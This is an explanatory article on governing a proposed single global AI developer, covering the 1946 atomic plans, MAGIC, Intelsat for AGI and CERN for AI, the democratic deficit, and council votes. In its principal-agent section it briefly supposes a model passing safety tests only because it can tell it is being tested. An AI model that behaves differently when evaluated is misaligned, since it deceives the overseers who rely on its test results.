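# Oversight, courts and democratic accountability for a single global AI developer

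## The proposed body and the checks it would escape

A global AI developer is a proposed body that several states would set up by treaty and that alone could develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Companies, universities and national governments would have to stay below a legal limit, usually a cap on the computing power used to train a single model. No such body exists, but several groups have drafted designs for one since 2023. Who could find out what an international organization is doing, and who could stop it, is an old problem that these designs make more pressing.

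The case for a single developer rests mostly on the harm that its supporters attribute to competition. As *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts it, today's developers treat one another as competitors, and a unified project could strike a better balance between building AI and making it safe. A monopoly could also pause at dangerous moments, ban some uses outright and guard its model weights more easily, according to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. (Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model; whoever holds them can run the model.)

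Supporters also see this danger. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* lists as a downside that the project could become powerful relative to any single state that signed the treaty. The overview in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) goes further, saying that if AI progress sped up enough, the first project to build AGI (AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people) could become a de facto world government.

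In December 2026, several competing companies are still developing the most advanced AI. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter described in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asked for a law that would, among other things, make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Measures like these add audits and delays but leave the developers as separate companies.

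### The plans of 1946

The best-known early plan of this type was for atomic energy. In March 1946 a group of consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, completed *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* for the US State Department. They concluded that a treaty against atomic weapons could not rest on inspection alone as long as nations ran the dangerous plants themselves. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, operate the mines and refineries, run the reactors and separation plants that could yield bomb material, and do its own research on explosives. Nations and private firms would still do safer work, such as running small research reactors, under licence.

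A monopoly also made cheating easier to spot. If only the Authority may mine uranium, any other mine is a violation, and inspectors don't have to work out what it is for, as they would if nations could mine for peaceful purposes. Designs for AI can use the same reasoning, with large training runs in place of mines.

The consultants wrote much less about who would oversee the Authority. They suggested "some integral organ of the United Nations, perhaps the Security Council itself", which would act somewhat as congressional committees and the Bureau of the Budget act toward American agencies, and left the details to later negotiation. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* covers physical safeguards in more detail. The Authority could never have defended its plants against the country around them, so the plan distributed plants and stockpiles among nations in a strategic balance. A government that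 seized the plants on its soil would face other nations equally equipped, and would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war.

That arrangement guarded against theft by states, and it would also have limited the Authority's own power. The Authority would have had at most a token guard, so its host states would always have been stronger and could have taken the plants back if it had gone wrong. States might not have that power over a body that runs the strongest AI.

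Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a revised version on June 14, 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept the monopoly on dangerous production and on explosives research, and added punishments that no great power could veto. Baruch listed five offences for the treaty to punish. They include seizing the Authority's property and interfering with its work, but none specifically covers misconduct by the Authority. He also wanted the Authority to be "the world's leader in the field of atomic knowledge", so that it could recognize misuse. Any overseer would then have known less than the Authority, a problem Baruch did not address.

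According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the Soviet Union answered with a plan that kept the veto and required all atomic weapons to be destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect. In December 1946 ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure overdetermined because by mid-1946 the US administration had given up hope of international control and both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda. The episode therefore shows how the Authority's designers thought about it, but not how it would have behaved.

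One of the limits Zaidi and Dafoe list for the analogy with AI bears directly on oversight. Nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a state can be sure of striking back after an attack, whereas the value of AI has no obvious plateau. An AI developer that led the world in knowledge might therefore also grow steadily more powerful relative to its members, while an atomic authority could have led in knowledge without doing so.

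### Designs for AI

Most proposals for international AI institutions would not create a monopoly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorts them into four models: a scientific commission, a standards body, a partnership that spreads access to advanced systems, and a joint project for safety research. The designs below all involve building powerful AI but differ in whether anyone else may build it.

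*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most complete monopoly, with MAGIC as the world's only advanced AI facility. Member states would ban training runs elsewhere above a threshold, which the paper suggests setting at 10<sup>24</sup> floating point operations (single arithmetical steps), and would make cloud-computing providers block anything larger. Over time they would also track advanced chips and restrict their export. The facility would be in a neutral place such as Singapore and have no internet connection. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, accept monitoring of their private lives, and sign secrecy agreements that they could be imprisoned for breaking.

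Hausenloy and colleagues describe oversight in much less detail than locks and guards. They mention "a monitoring agency" that would check whether the best safety techniques are in use, and say that an auditing mechanism like the International Atomic Energy Agency could complement the consortium. They describe no council, voting rule, court or procedure for removing a director. They set out to sketch a vision and put political feasibility aside, but the secrecy they do specify would bind the people an overseer would need to hear from.

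Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" takes its name from the organization that set up the first global satellite communications network. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Private companies would do the development under contract, overseen by a board of governors with votes in proportion to investment. The project would claim a weaker monopoly than MAGIC. Under Forethought's draft treaty, a member may train a model above 10<sup>27</sup> operations if the project approves and can verify that the model will not become able to meaningfully automate AI research. China could join but would not be a founder, so the monopoly might not cover the whole world. "Intelsat for AGI" is presented as work in progress and lists concentration of power among the main reasons to hesitate over having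 a single project at all.

Several different plans are called "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory whose member states jointly fund and manage its instruments. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes a civilian project that would pool the resources of many companies and countries and become the leading developer. He does not want it to replace private companies entirely, but he wants its lead to be so large that a small project could not catch up even by ignoring safety. That lead would give it much of a monopoly's power without the legal exclusivity. Brundage acknowledges that a badly designed version could make the concentration of power worse. He proposes centralizing the technology while spreading out the decisions, for instance by requiring wide consent for high-stakes choices and leaving some to randomly selected people.

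Other proposals do not involve a monopoly. *Building CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, proposes a European institution that would work alongside industry, at an estimated cost of 30 to 35 billion euros over three years. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, want mid-sized economies to pool their computing power and talent to compete with American and Chinese developers. Both bodies would need oversight like any public institution, but they would have rivals, and their customers could go elsewhere.

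### What accountability requires

In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, Grant and Keohane (2005) define accountability as the right of some actors to hold others to a set of standards, to judge whether they have met them, and to impose sanctions if they have not. Judging requires information, so accountability has three parts: standards, information and sanctions. A council that receives full reports but cannot dismiss anyone lacks sanctions. It would be little better off if it could dismiss the director but learned only what the director chose to tell it.

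Accountability in this sense always comes after the act. Grant and Keohane separate it from checks and balances, which prevent an act by requiring someone else's agreement. An American president's veto is a check, while impeachment is a form of accountability. The difference matters more for an AI developer than for a development bank, which can stop paying out a bad loan. Once a developer has released model weights to the public, it cannot recall them, and punishing the director afterwards does not help. The prospect of punishment may still deter irreversible decisions like this, but much would depend on who has to consent to them beforehand.

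People also disagree about whether a body should be judged by the people or states that entrusted it with its powers or by everyone its actions affect. Officials of the World Bank can point out that they answer to member states; campaigners reply that the Bank does not answer to the people who live with its policies. Each side is right by its own definition of accountability. Grant and Keohane think international organizations are in many respects more accountable than powerful states. But they were writing about bodies such as the World Bank and the World Trade Organization, which scholars of international relations usually regard as weak next to states. Their conclusion probably does not carry over to an organization stronger than most of its members.

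International organizations tend to have a similar basic structure. An assembly of all member states meets infrequently. Between its meetings, a smaller council (also called a board or an executive committee in treaties) does most of the supervising. Representatives of member states sit on the council and vote on the organization's decisions. An executive head, such as a director-general or secretary-general, runs the organization, and a permanent staff, the secretariat, does the work. At the International Atomic Energy Agency, these organs are the General Conference, a 35-seat Board of Governors, the Director General and the Secretariat. Some organizations also have a court, an assembly of parliamentarians, or auditors and inspectors with some independence from the executive head.

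The AI designs vary in how much of this layout they specify. Forethought specifies little beyond a council. CFG proposes a board of member representatives and two independent expert boards, one to keep the institution to its mission and one to advise on scaling and deployment, but member countries keep ultimate control.

### Four checks that would weaken

Today's AI companies operate under constraints that do not depend on international organizations. None of these constraints works especially well, but creating a single global AI developer would remove or weaken four of them at once.

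The most obvious check a single developer would escape is scrutiny by rivals. A company's competitors can test its products, dispute its safety claims and hire its unhappy staff. Brundage wants companies to go further and attack one another's systems in search of flaws, because some of the best experts work for companies other than the one that built the model. After a merger those experts would be colleagues, under the same secrecy rules. MAGIC would add clauses that keep departing scientists out of similar work, so within some years few outsiders might know enough to contradict the people inside. Supporters of a single developer intend to end rivalry because they blame it for haste, but this would also remove a source of independent expertise that the designs would have to replace.

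Customers can leave a company, or at least threaten to. Abecassis and colleagues observe that private firms can switch suppliers when dependence becomes a problem, while citizens cannot opt out of public services such as tax, health and education that run on a foreign supplier's AI. With one frontier developer, firms would be in nearly the same position as citizens, because they could switch only to weaker models below the legal limit. Under Forethought's draft, the project's members could also threaten to cut off countries outside the project. They would decide which of these countries are "in good standing", and so get access to its models and a share of the profits, and which lose all AI-related trade.

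National courts and regulators can enforce the law against companies because companies have offices, money and managers within reach. A judge can order a firm to hand over documents or pay damages. International organizations usually have immunity, which keeps national courts from hearing cases against them. Member states have a decent reason to grant it, since none of them wants another member's courts to run a shared institution. Forethought's draft treaty has no clause on immunity. Its contractors, as ordinary companies, would presumably remain subject to national law unless the final treaty shielded them. For MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues suggest national oversight of training runs above one threshold and a default ban above a second, higher one. The largest runs, which most need a regulator, would then take place inside the consortium, where the proposal gives national regulators no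 role.

The last of the four is an elected government's power to change the law by itself. A parliament that dislikes how a company behaves on its territory can pass a statute without foreign consent. To change a treaty body's rules, it has to persuade other governments, and Forethought's draft requires more than a simple majority for an amendment. As *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues, a project under several democratically accountable governments raises fewer concerns about legitimacy than a purely national one. Citizens of countries without a frontier company also have little say over one now, but their governments would hold only a share in a collective decision. A government could withdraw, but the developer would carry on without it, and a country that then tried to train its own frontier models would face exclusion from AI-related trade.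 Under this plan, the United States would have half the computing power on its soil and a majority of the votes. It would keep a good part of the control it has over American companies today, while the other members would depend mostly on what the treaty gave them.

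## The chain from voters to the body, and the debate over the democratic deficit

A citizen of a member state could influence a global AI developer only indirectly, through a delegation chain. Voters elect a parliament, the parliament supports a government, the government instructs its representative on the council, the council supervises the executive head, and the executive head directs the staff. Critics say there is a democratic deficit when a body at the far end of such a chain makes binding decisions that citizens cannot adequately influence, contest or reverse. Most of the debate is about the European Union, which is a favorable test case because it has a directly elected parliament, as few other international organizations do.

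### What each link loses

Voters rarely choose a government for its policy toward an international organization. In *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix (2006) describe national elections in Europe as contests over domestic issues, with parties colluding to keep the EU off the agenda. Elections to the European Parliament are not much better, because parties and the media treat them as mid-term verdicts on the national government. Governing parties tend to lose them whatever their position on Europe. A voter who trusts a government on pensions but dislikes its AI policy has only one vote for both issues, and may well choose based on pensions.

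Voters lose more control when their government negotiates abroad. At home, a parliament can question ministers and dismiss the cabinet. Follesdal and Hix argue that ministers escape much of this control in Brussels, even though every national parliament has a committee on European affairs. When they wrote, the Council of Ministers, where governments vote on EU laws, made most of its legislative decisions in secret. Outsiders could not reliably learn who had proposed what or which amendments had failed, so a minister who came home with an unpopular law could blame the other governments.

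Majority voting weakens this link further, since a government can do what its parliament wants and still be outvoted. Forethought's plan gives the United States a majority, so Japanese or German voters could replace their government without changing any decision the council takes by simple majority.

The staff's discretion weakens the link between them and the council. As Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane (2006) point out in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, no modern state could function if its officials put most of their decisions to a democratic vote. A line still runs from each citizen to each official, but at some point the popular will has a "merely nominal" effect, and an international organization makes the line longer. Its council also learns about the work largely from the staff it is supposed to judge. A delegate to a global AI developer could ask for safety test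 results, but would not know to ask about a test that nobody had reported.

EU officials have less of this advantage. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik's *In Defence of the 'Democratic Deficit'* (2002) counts 20 commissioners with their staffs, 15 national delegations, over 600 parliamentarians and thousands of national officials taking part in EU policy. He argued that with so many people involved, nobody could monopolize information. At MAGIC, the secrecy rules would make such a monopoly easy. Other designs might be more open, but any developer that guards dangerous knowledge will have some reason to limit what it tells its council.

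### Dahl's scepticism

In *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999), the political theorist Robert Dahl concluded that "an international organization is not and probably cannot be a democracy". According to a later article with nearly the same title, *Can International Organisations Be Democratic?* (2019), his reasons were that international organizations often escape the checks that other democratic institutions could provide, and that their bureaucracies are badly equipped to find out what a large public wants.

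Size is part of the problem. Follesdal and Hix draw on Dahl's earlier work with Edward Tufte, which describes a trade-off in which citizens have more effect in a small political unit, but a large unit can handle problems that small ones cannot. A global AI developer would be at the far end of this trade-off. Its supporters want it because no single country can end the competition between developers, but its global scale would also make each citizen's share of control tiny.

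Voting rules cannot easily fix this. *A comment on Dahl's skepticism* (1999), an economist's reply in the same volume, accepts Dahl's argument and adds that member states differ vastly in population and are not all democracies. If each state has one vote, a citizen of a small country counts for far more than a citizen of a large one. If votes are allocated by population, some of the largest shares go to governments that their own people cannot remove. Forethought's proposal avoids both problems by tying votes to investment and starting with nine democracies as founders. But most of the world's people live elsewhere and would have no vote in the council.

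Follesdal and Hix accept that large democracies find it hard to identify a general good, but they deny that this justifies handing decisions to unaccountable authorities, since the disagreements would still exist, hidden from the public. Dahl's thesis leaves open whether states should create a global AI developer. If they do, it implies that they should not call the developer democratic just because its members are, and that they would need some other way to control it.

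### Experts and redistribution

Good results might make up for weak participation. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which a government has when its decisions reflect what citizens want, from output legitimacy, which it has when its decisions solve their problems. An independent central bank has little input legitimacy, but people tolerate that as long as prices stay stable.

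Giandomenico Majone, a scholar of regulation, defended the EU on similar grounds. As Follesdal and Hix present it, he sees the EU as a large regulatory agency meant to correct market failures. Such corrections should be Pareto improvements, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses. A majority would then have nothing to decide, and giving it control would do harm because it would bend the rules toward its own short-term interests. In his view, the EU's problem is a lack of credibility, which he would remedy through more open decisions, review by courts and ombudsmen, greater expertise, and protection for minorities.

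In a reply to Moravcsik, Majone (2018) calls the democratic deficit "largely a pseudo-problem". He adds that debate helps when people are looking for an efficient solution but is counterproductive when the issue is redistribution, and cites the endless arguments over European farm subsidies. His defence therefore covers an expert body that looks for efficient solutions, but not one that takes from some people and gives to others.

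Follesdal and Hix agree with the principle but doubt that EU policies fit it. They place policies on a continuum from efficient to redistributive. Food safety standards and court rulings on property are at the efficient end, followed by interest rates and competition policy. Most market regulation comes next, since it usually has winners and losers, and spending programmes are at the redistributive end. Interest rates are not at the efficient end because central banks are independent for a different reason. A government has an incentive to promise low inflation and then break the promise when it becomes inconvenient, so it hands the decision to someone who will keep the promise.

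Some of a global AI developer's work would be near the efficient end, because almost nobody gains if thieves copy its model weights or if a model helps an amateur make a pathogen. Deciding whether to delay a risky model looks more like setting an interest rate, because some people lose either way. People who are ill now might gain from faster medical research, while people who fear an accident would gain from delay. But governments may promise caution and then push for an early release before an election, which is a decent argument for giving the decision to somebody they cannot pressure.

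The choices with the widest effects are harder to defend in this way:

- The model spec is the document that states how an AI system is meant to behave and whose instructions it follows. Someone has to decide what the system will say about abortion or a disputed border, and whether it will help a citizen organize against a government. No test can show that one answer is correct. Majone's category of policies that need a majority includes those that choose between values as well as those that move money.
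- Access to the models is worth a great deal to those who have it, and under Forethought's draft the members would decide which outside countries get it.
- The sharing of gains is redistribution in the plainest sense, because with a fixed sum of profits a larger share for one member is a smaller share for another. The EU's budget negotiations are the nearest comparison, and governments have fought over who pays and who receives in every one of them.

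A central bank also has a narrow goal that outsiders can check against published prices, but nobody could check a model spec or a list of approved countries against a similar number. Majone's argument therefore supports an independent office for safety testing and security, and perhaps for the timing of releases, but not giving the same experts control over the other decisions.

One could try to separate the two kinds of work, as Follesdal and Hix propose for the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under their proposal, independent agencies would take over merger control and enforcement monitoring, while the Commission's programme and budget proposals would be open to political contest. The line would be harder to draw at an AI developer. If its safety office refused to send the newest model to a country whose data centres it considered insecure, the judgement would be technical, but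 the country would lose income, and its government would suspect that rivals on the council wanted this outcome. Splitting the work would still help, because the office would have to publish or at least record a safety reason that others could dispute.

According to Moravcsik, Scharpf himself worried that the EU treaties made it easier to open markets than to protect people from the consequences, and left welfare to national governments that had to compete for investment. Moravcsik replies that there was little evidence of a race to the bottom and that welfare spending had stayed fairly stable. The worry may be better founded for AI, because a global developer could sell systems that replace workers in every member state, while national governments paid the unemployment benefits and had only a share in decisions about how fast this happened.

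Output legitimacy also depends on people being able to judge the output, which is difficult here. People notice inflation in shops, but they would see nothing if the developer prevented a catastrophe, and the developer is the main source for the claim that there was anything to prevent. With no other frontier developer for comparison, they also could not tell whether another would have done better.

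### Moravcsik's case for indirect checks

Moravcsik defends the EU without claiming that its policies have no losers. He compares it with real national democracies, which also leave monetary policy, prosecutions and constitutional rulings to people whom voters do not elect. He argues that the EU looks undemocratic largely because it specializes in these tasks. He defends insulating them because most citizens have no time to master technical questions, minorities need protection from majorities, and a small group that cares intensely about a policy can dominate open politics at everyone else's expense.

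He trusts the delegation chain because national governments control their representatives in Brussels. These representatives act under constant instruction, and their governments can recall them at will, which is often easier than removing a member of parliament. But much of his case is that the EU could do little even if this control failed. In 2002 its revenue was limited to about 1.3 percent of GDP. Its staff was about one-fortieth the size of the comparable US federal civilian workforce, and it had no police or army. Everyday legislation needed between 74 and 100 percent of the weighted votes in the Council of Ministers, and national administrations then had to carry out most of it. In some fields, governments that disliked a common policy could opt out or work through another organization.

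Most of these limits would not apply to a global AI developer. It would have its own income if it sold access to its models, and it would run those models itself, so it would not need national officials to carry out its decisions. Opting out would mean using weaker AI. The developer might have no police either, but governments already treat advanced hacking as a form of force, and the strongest AI systems are good at it.

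States could copy the EU's high voting thresholds. These would help if the staff needed the council's approval to train or release a model, because a deadlock would then stop them. But if the council had to vote to intervene, a higher threshold would make it harder to stop the staff. Follesdal and Hix argue that in the EU and the United States, rules requiring wide agreement favour whoever benefits from the status quo. They mention the American gun lobby, which has repeatedly blocked restrictions that most voters supported. At a fast-moving AI developer, the status quo could be a training run already under way, which would continue unless enough of the council agreed to stop it.

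Moravcsik also argues that voters do not care enough about EU business to take part in it. In most West European democracies, the five issues that mattered most to voters were health care, education, law and order, pensions and social security, and taxation, and none was mainly an EU responsibility. AI would affect several of these directly, since public services could come to run on the developer's models. Voters' strong interest in these issues should therefore count against insulating decisions about AI from voters, if the case for insulation depends on low interest.

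Moravcsik approves of some insulated bodies, but he criticizes the European Central Bank for being more independent of political pressure than any national central bank he knows of, without a convincing reason. A global AI developer would have a much broader task than a central bank. It would be hard to defend by Moravcsik's own standard, which is comparison with national practice, because democracies have rarely given an insulated agency a monopoly over a general-purpose technology.

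### Why contests matter

Follesdal and Hix concede to Moravcsik that EU policies may be close to what the middle of the European electorate wants, but they object that the match could be luck. A kind ruler whom nobody can remove may govern well, but the subjects cannot ensure that this continues or that the successor will be equally kind. Institutions have to make good policy reliable, and competition for office is one of the few mechanisms that do so.

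They also dispute the idea that voters arrive with fixed preferences for institutions to satisfy. People form their views on a complicated policy, and learn that it matters, by hearing rival parties argue over it. Low interest in the EU might therefore result from the lack of party competition over it, in which case Moravcsik cannot use that low interest to show that competition would be pointless.

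This objection applies with some force to a model spec. Few people have a settled opinion on when an AI should refuse a lawful request, or whether it should follow its user or its developer when they disagree. If the developer surveyed the public and wrote the average answer into the spec, it would be recording what people thought before they had heard the opposing arguments. At present, users can at least compare systems from several companies that behave differently. With a single developer, they would lose this comparison unless it offered several versions of its models.

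Follesdal and Hix add that the EU has no recognized opposition, meaning a group that accepts the system and offers to run it differently, so citizens who dislike a policy turn to parties that want to leave or abolish the EU. A global AI developer could face the same problem with higher stakes. A voter who thought the developer's spec was biased might find that the only party taking up the complaint wanted to leave the treaty and restart a national programme, reviving the race the treaty was meant to end.

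Their remedy is modest. They want a more open contest for the Commission presidency, with candidates who publish manifestos before the European elections, and a Council of Ministers that discloses who proposed what and who lost. Candidates to head a global AI developer could publish manifestos too, and its council could publish its votes on the spec and on access. This would have few drawbacks, though some security votes would have to stay secret for a time.

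It is much less clear that a global contest would achieve anything. Europe has party families that cross borders and a parliament in which they compete. Buchanan and Keohane find nothing similar worldwide. They see no global public that regularly discusses common problems and no agreement that the world should govern itself democratically. Follesdal and Hix answer a similar objection about Europe by arguing that a shared political identity can grow out of elections, as national identities did. But national identities grew slowly, and if AI progress is fast, a global developer could make its most important choices long before a global identity existed.

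Elections also come after the fact, so they help only with mistakes that can be undone. A new majority can cut a farm subsidy or rewrite part of a model spec, but it cannot take back released model weights. Members can restore an excluded country's access, but a few years without the best AI might leave its economy permanently behind. The case for contests is therefore strongest for the spec, prices and the division of profits. For irreversible steps, each country's government would need a say in advance, and its voters would need to know how the government used it.

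### A standard for global institutions

Buchanan and Keohane look for a standard of legitimacy that a global institution could meet. They define legitimacy as the right to rule, which means that the institution is justified in making rules and people have reasons to comply that do not depend on liking each rule. They argue that the consent of states is not enough, because a government that abuses its citizens has no legitimacy to pass on. Consent by democracies is better, and they presume that an institution without it is illegitimate. But it is still insufficient, partly because officials have discretion and partly because democracies tend to neglect foreigners' interests.

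They also doubt that weak states consent freely. Staying out of the World Trade Organization would harm a small democracy so much that its membership is hardly voluntary. Staying out of a global AI developer could be even more harmful. If exclusion means losing AI-related trade, a long list of signatures would mainly be evidence that states could not bear the consequences of refusing.

Instead of consent alone, they propose three criteria. The institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights. It must bring benefits that the alternatives would not, and it must have integrity, which roughly means that its conduct matches its professed goals and procedures. They also want outsiders to have enough information to challenge the institution's goals and get them revised. A global AI developer might easily meet the first criterion. The comparison with alternatives would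 be contentious, since people who think competing companies are safe enough will see little benefit in a monopoly.

The more basic problem is that Buchanan and Keohane wrote this standard for weaker bodies. The institutions they have in mind need the consent of states for their major actions and generally have no coercive power, which is why they think the standards for a state would be too strict. In *Tying Legitimacy to Political Power*, Antoinette Scherz argues that the standard should rise with an institution's power. She measures that power by the range of issues the institution covers, how sensitive they are, whether its rules apply to people directly or only through national law, and what effects it has in practice. On her account, every institution must be broadly transparent, do better than having no institution at all, and have no clearly superior alternative that states could feasibly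 create. The other requirements accumulate as the level of power rises.

| Power of the institution | Human rights | Accountability | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Respect them | Consent of democratic states | None required |
| Medium | Promote them | Rights to contest decisions | Rights to deliberate |
| High | Protect them | Representation through democratic states | Rights for individuals and states |

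Scherz puts the International Telecommunication Union at the low level and the EU at the high level. Her scheme covers institutions that set binding rules, and a model spec binds the model rather than the person using it. But if people depend on one developer's systems for work and public services, a refusal built into the model restricts them much as a rule would, and no national parliament has to approve it first. The developer would also deal with many sensitive issues, so it would belong at the high level with the EU, if not above it.

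Whether the public would accept such a body is a separate question from whether it has a right to rule. Moravcsik observes that courts and agencies are often more popular than legislatures, and that the European Court of Human Rights is widely respected with almost no democratic input. People may be less patient with a body that decides who gets access and income. Scherz notes that international institutions tend to attract more political conflict as they gain authority. Popularity would also be weak evidence here, because many people would form their opinion of the developer with help from its own AI.

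At the high level of Scherz's scale, both individuals and their governments need rights of participation. If Dahl is right, nobody knows how to give individuals such rights globally. States could look for partial substitutes, or they could give the developer less power so that a lower level of the scale applies, for example by leaving the model spec to national parliaments and the division of profits to the treaty.

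## Member-state councils: votes, information and dismissal

Even a developer with reduced powers would need supervision, and most designs leave this to a council of member states. A council votes on policy and the budget, receives reports, and appoints and dismisses the executive head. At the physics laboratory CERN, for example, the council approves the programme of activities and the budget, admits new members and appoints the director-general, according to a presentation by CERN (2017).

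The director-general prepares the scientific, technical and administrative proposals on which the CERN council decides, so the council mostly accepts or rejects plans that somebody else wrote. In CERN's early years, its physicists often told the council that a decision was urgent, or that the Americans would otherwise win the race, and the civil servants on the council found these claims hard to dispute. A global AI developer would have no legal rival to point to, but it could warn of secret projects in countries outside the treaty.

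### Principal-agent theory

Political scientists often analyse councils and executive heads with principal-agent theory. A principal hires an agent to do a job, as shareholders hire a manager, but the agent has its own interests and knows more about the work. The principal can choose agents carefully, demand and check reports, and threaten to dismiss the agent or cut its budget. All of these take time or money, so the agent always keeps some freedom.

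Suppose the staff of a global AI developer report that a new model has passed its safety tests. To judge the report, a delegate would need to know how many versions failed before one passed, and whether that one behaved well only because it could tell it was being tested. Only the staff could easily answer these questions, and they would also have the most to lose from a bad answer.

Another problem is that a council consists of several principals who disagree, and greater disagreement gives the head more freedom to act. If overruling the head takes two-thirds of the votes, the head can follow any course that slightly more than a third of the members prefer to the alternative. Some members might want faster releases and others more caution. The head could side with the first group on one decision and the second on the next, without two-thirds of the council ever opposing the same decision.

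### Evidence on state control

Many people who accept this theory worry that the officials of international organizations will pursue their own aims while member states look on. Ranjit Lall's *Making International Institutions Work* (2023) argues that this worry is mostly misplaced, and that member states do more damage than officials because they use the organizations for narrow national purposes. His earlier article, *Beyond Institutional Design*, tested this view with what he describes as the first quantitative dataset on the performance of international organizations.

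The book covers 54 institutions, including the World Food Programme and the World Health Organization. Lall measures their performance using ratings by Australia, Denmark, the Netherlands, Sweden, the United Kingdom and a network of donor countries. He also distinguishes an institution's formal autonomy, its freedom from governments on paper, from the freedom it has in practice.

Only autonomy in practice was associated with better performance. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between institutions) corresponded to a rise from the median performance rating to the 74th percentile, compared with the 52nd for the same increase in formal autonomy. Formal autonomy also did little to predict autonomy in practice, and the relationship was, if anything, slightly negative.

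Two other factors better predicted how much freedom institutions had. Institutions had more if they worked closely with many non-governmental partners, and if they did work that governments find expensive to monitor. Those that designed programmes, ran operations or allocated resources tended to have more freedom, while those that helped governments reach agreements tended to have less.

Good performance might also cause autonomy, since governments may leave a successful organization alone. Lall used a statistical method that estimates both effects together. He found that each affects the other, and the estimated effect of autonomy on performance became larger. The same increase now took an institution to the 86th percentile. But the method assumes that partners and types of work affect performance only through autonomy, which is doubtful. A food agency with many local partners probably delivers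 more food whether or not governments interfere.

Lall's results give only weak support to the idea that heads gain freedom by playing members off against one another. He used votes in the UN General Assembly to measure how much members' foreign policies differ, and found no clear relationship between those differences and autonomy in practice. But this measure is rough, because two governments can disagree about most wars and still want the same thing from a health agency.

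A global AI developer would have most of the features associated with independence from governments. Delegates would find it hard to monitor its work designing and running systems and allocating computing power. Contractors would depend on its money, and hospitals and companies on its models, so these powerful partners might side with it if the council tried to cut its budget or halt a service. The council could therefore have less control in practice than the treaty gave it.

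Whether this would be bad depends on how the developer used its freedom. Lall's findings suggest that governments would do harm if they pressed for contracts for their own companies or early access for their own armies. But his ratings measure how well an organization does its job, and a developer could build AI very well and still be dangerous. None of the 54 institutions could have threatened its own members, so we cannot infer from the data how much freedom would be safe for one that could.

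### Expert boards

CFG's blueprint for a European "CERN for AI" aims to give delegates better information without letting them run the institution. Like Lall, it warns of interference, since countries with influence over programme funding might favour their own industries. Its Member Representative Board, the equivalent of a council, would therefore decide on strategy and leave daily work to an executive director. Each country would nominate one representative, whom the board would have to approve by supermajority. Each country's voting power could depend partly on how much it had invested.

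CFG wants politicians rather than scientists on this board because, it argues, AI is already political and a board that only looked neutral would invite hidden influence. But politicians would need advice from people other than the staff they supervise, so the blueprint adds two boards of experts.

- The Mission Alignment Board would audit the institution on strategic matters and publish parts of its findings, with protection from management influence. It would also draft a plan for adding new checks as AI becomes more capable.
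- The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on expanding programmes and releasing models. Its experts would work outside the executive director's authority. They would help the leadership write the safety and security rules, and then audit whether the institution follows them.

These boards would clearly improve on a council that hears only from management, because delegates could compare the director's account with an audit by someone the director cannot dismiss. But both boards mostly advise, and neither could stop a training run on its own authority.

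Two details would also weaken the boards' independence. Members of the Mission Alignment Board would propose their own successors, subject to approval by the country representatives. This would preserve experience, but a board that had grown too close to management could keep choosing like-minded people. The Scaling and Deployment Board would audit rules it had helped write, so it might be slow to notice that a rule was inadequate.

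A more serious weakness is that one passage of the blueprint requires the executive director, as well as the country representatives, to approve the plan for adding new checks. The director could therefore veto new limits on the director's own power. Another passage would leave final approval to the country representatives, which is the better rule.

The Member Representative Board would receive quarterly reports, which is normal for a research institute but infrequent for a frontier AI developer. The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes could begin and end between two reports. To influence such a decision, a council would need to hear about it when it arose. No one would formally oversee the country representatives, although CFG expects them to serve the citizens of all member countries.

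### Votes in Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's plan allocates votes according to shares of ownership in the project. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them. The project would reserve 10 percent for countries in good standing, with half divided equally and half by population. Later members could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages.

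Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Forethought accepts this because it doubts that the United States would join on weaker terms, and because the arrangement allows quick decisions. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States could block any of these, but would need another 14.7 percentage points to pass one. The other founders' 15 points would be just enough. If one founder with more than a third of a point refused, the United States would need support from later members.

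The list of major decisions is therefore the main limit on American power. It includes choosing the company that develops the AI, setting limits on the model spec, deploying a model, releasing model weights, judging whether a country is in good standing and amending the treaty. It does not include starting a training run, approving the budget or allowing a member to train a large model of its own.

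The treaty would also have to define deployment. If deployment meant only releases to customers, the United States could decide alone to use a new model inside the project, for instance to speed up AI research. The project's safety policy, which also needs two-thirds of the votes, could close this gap if it set conditions for training and internal use.

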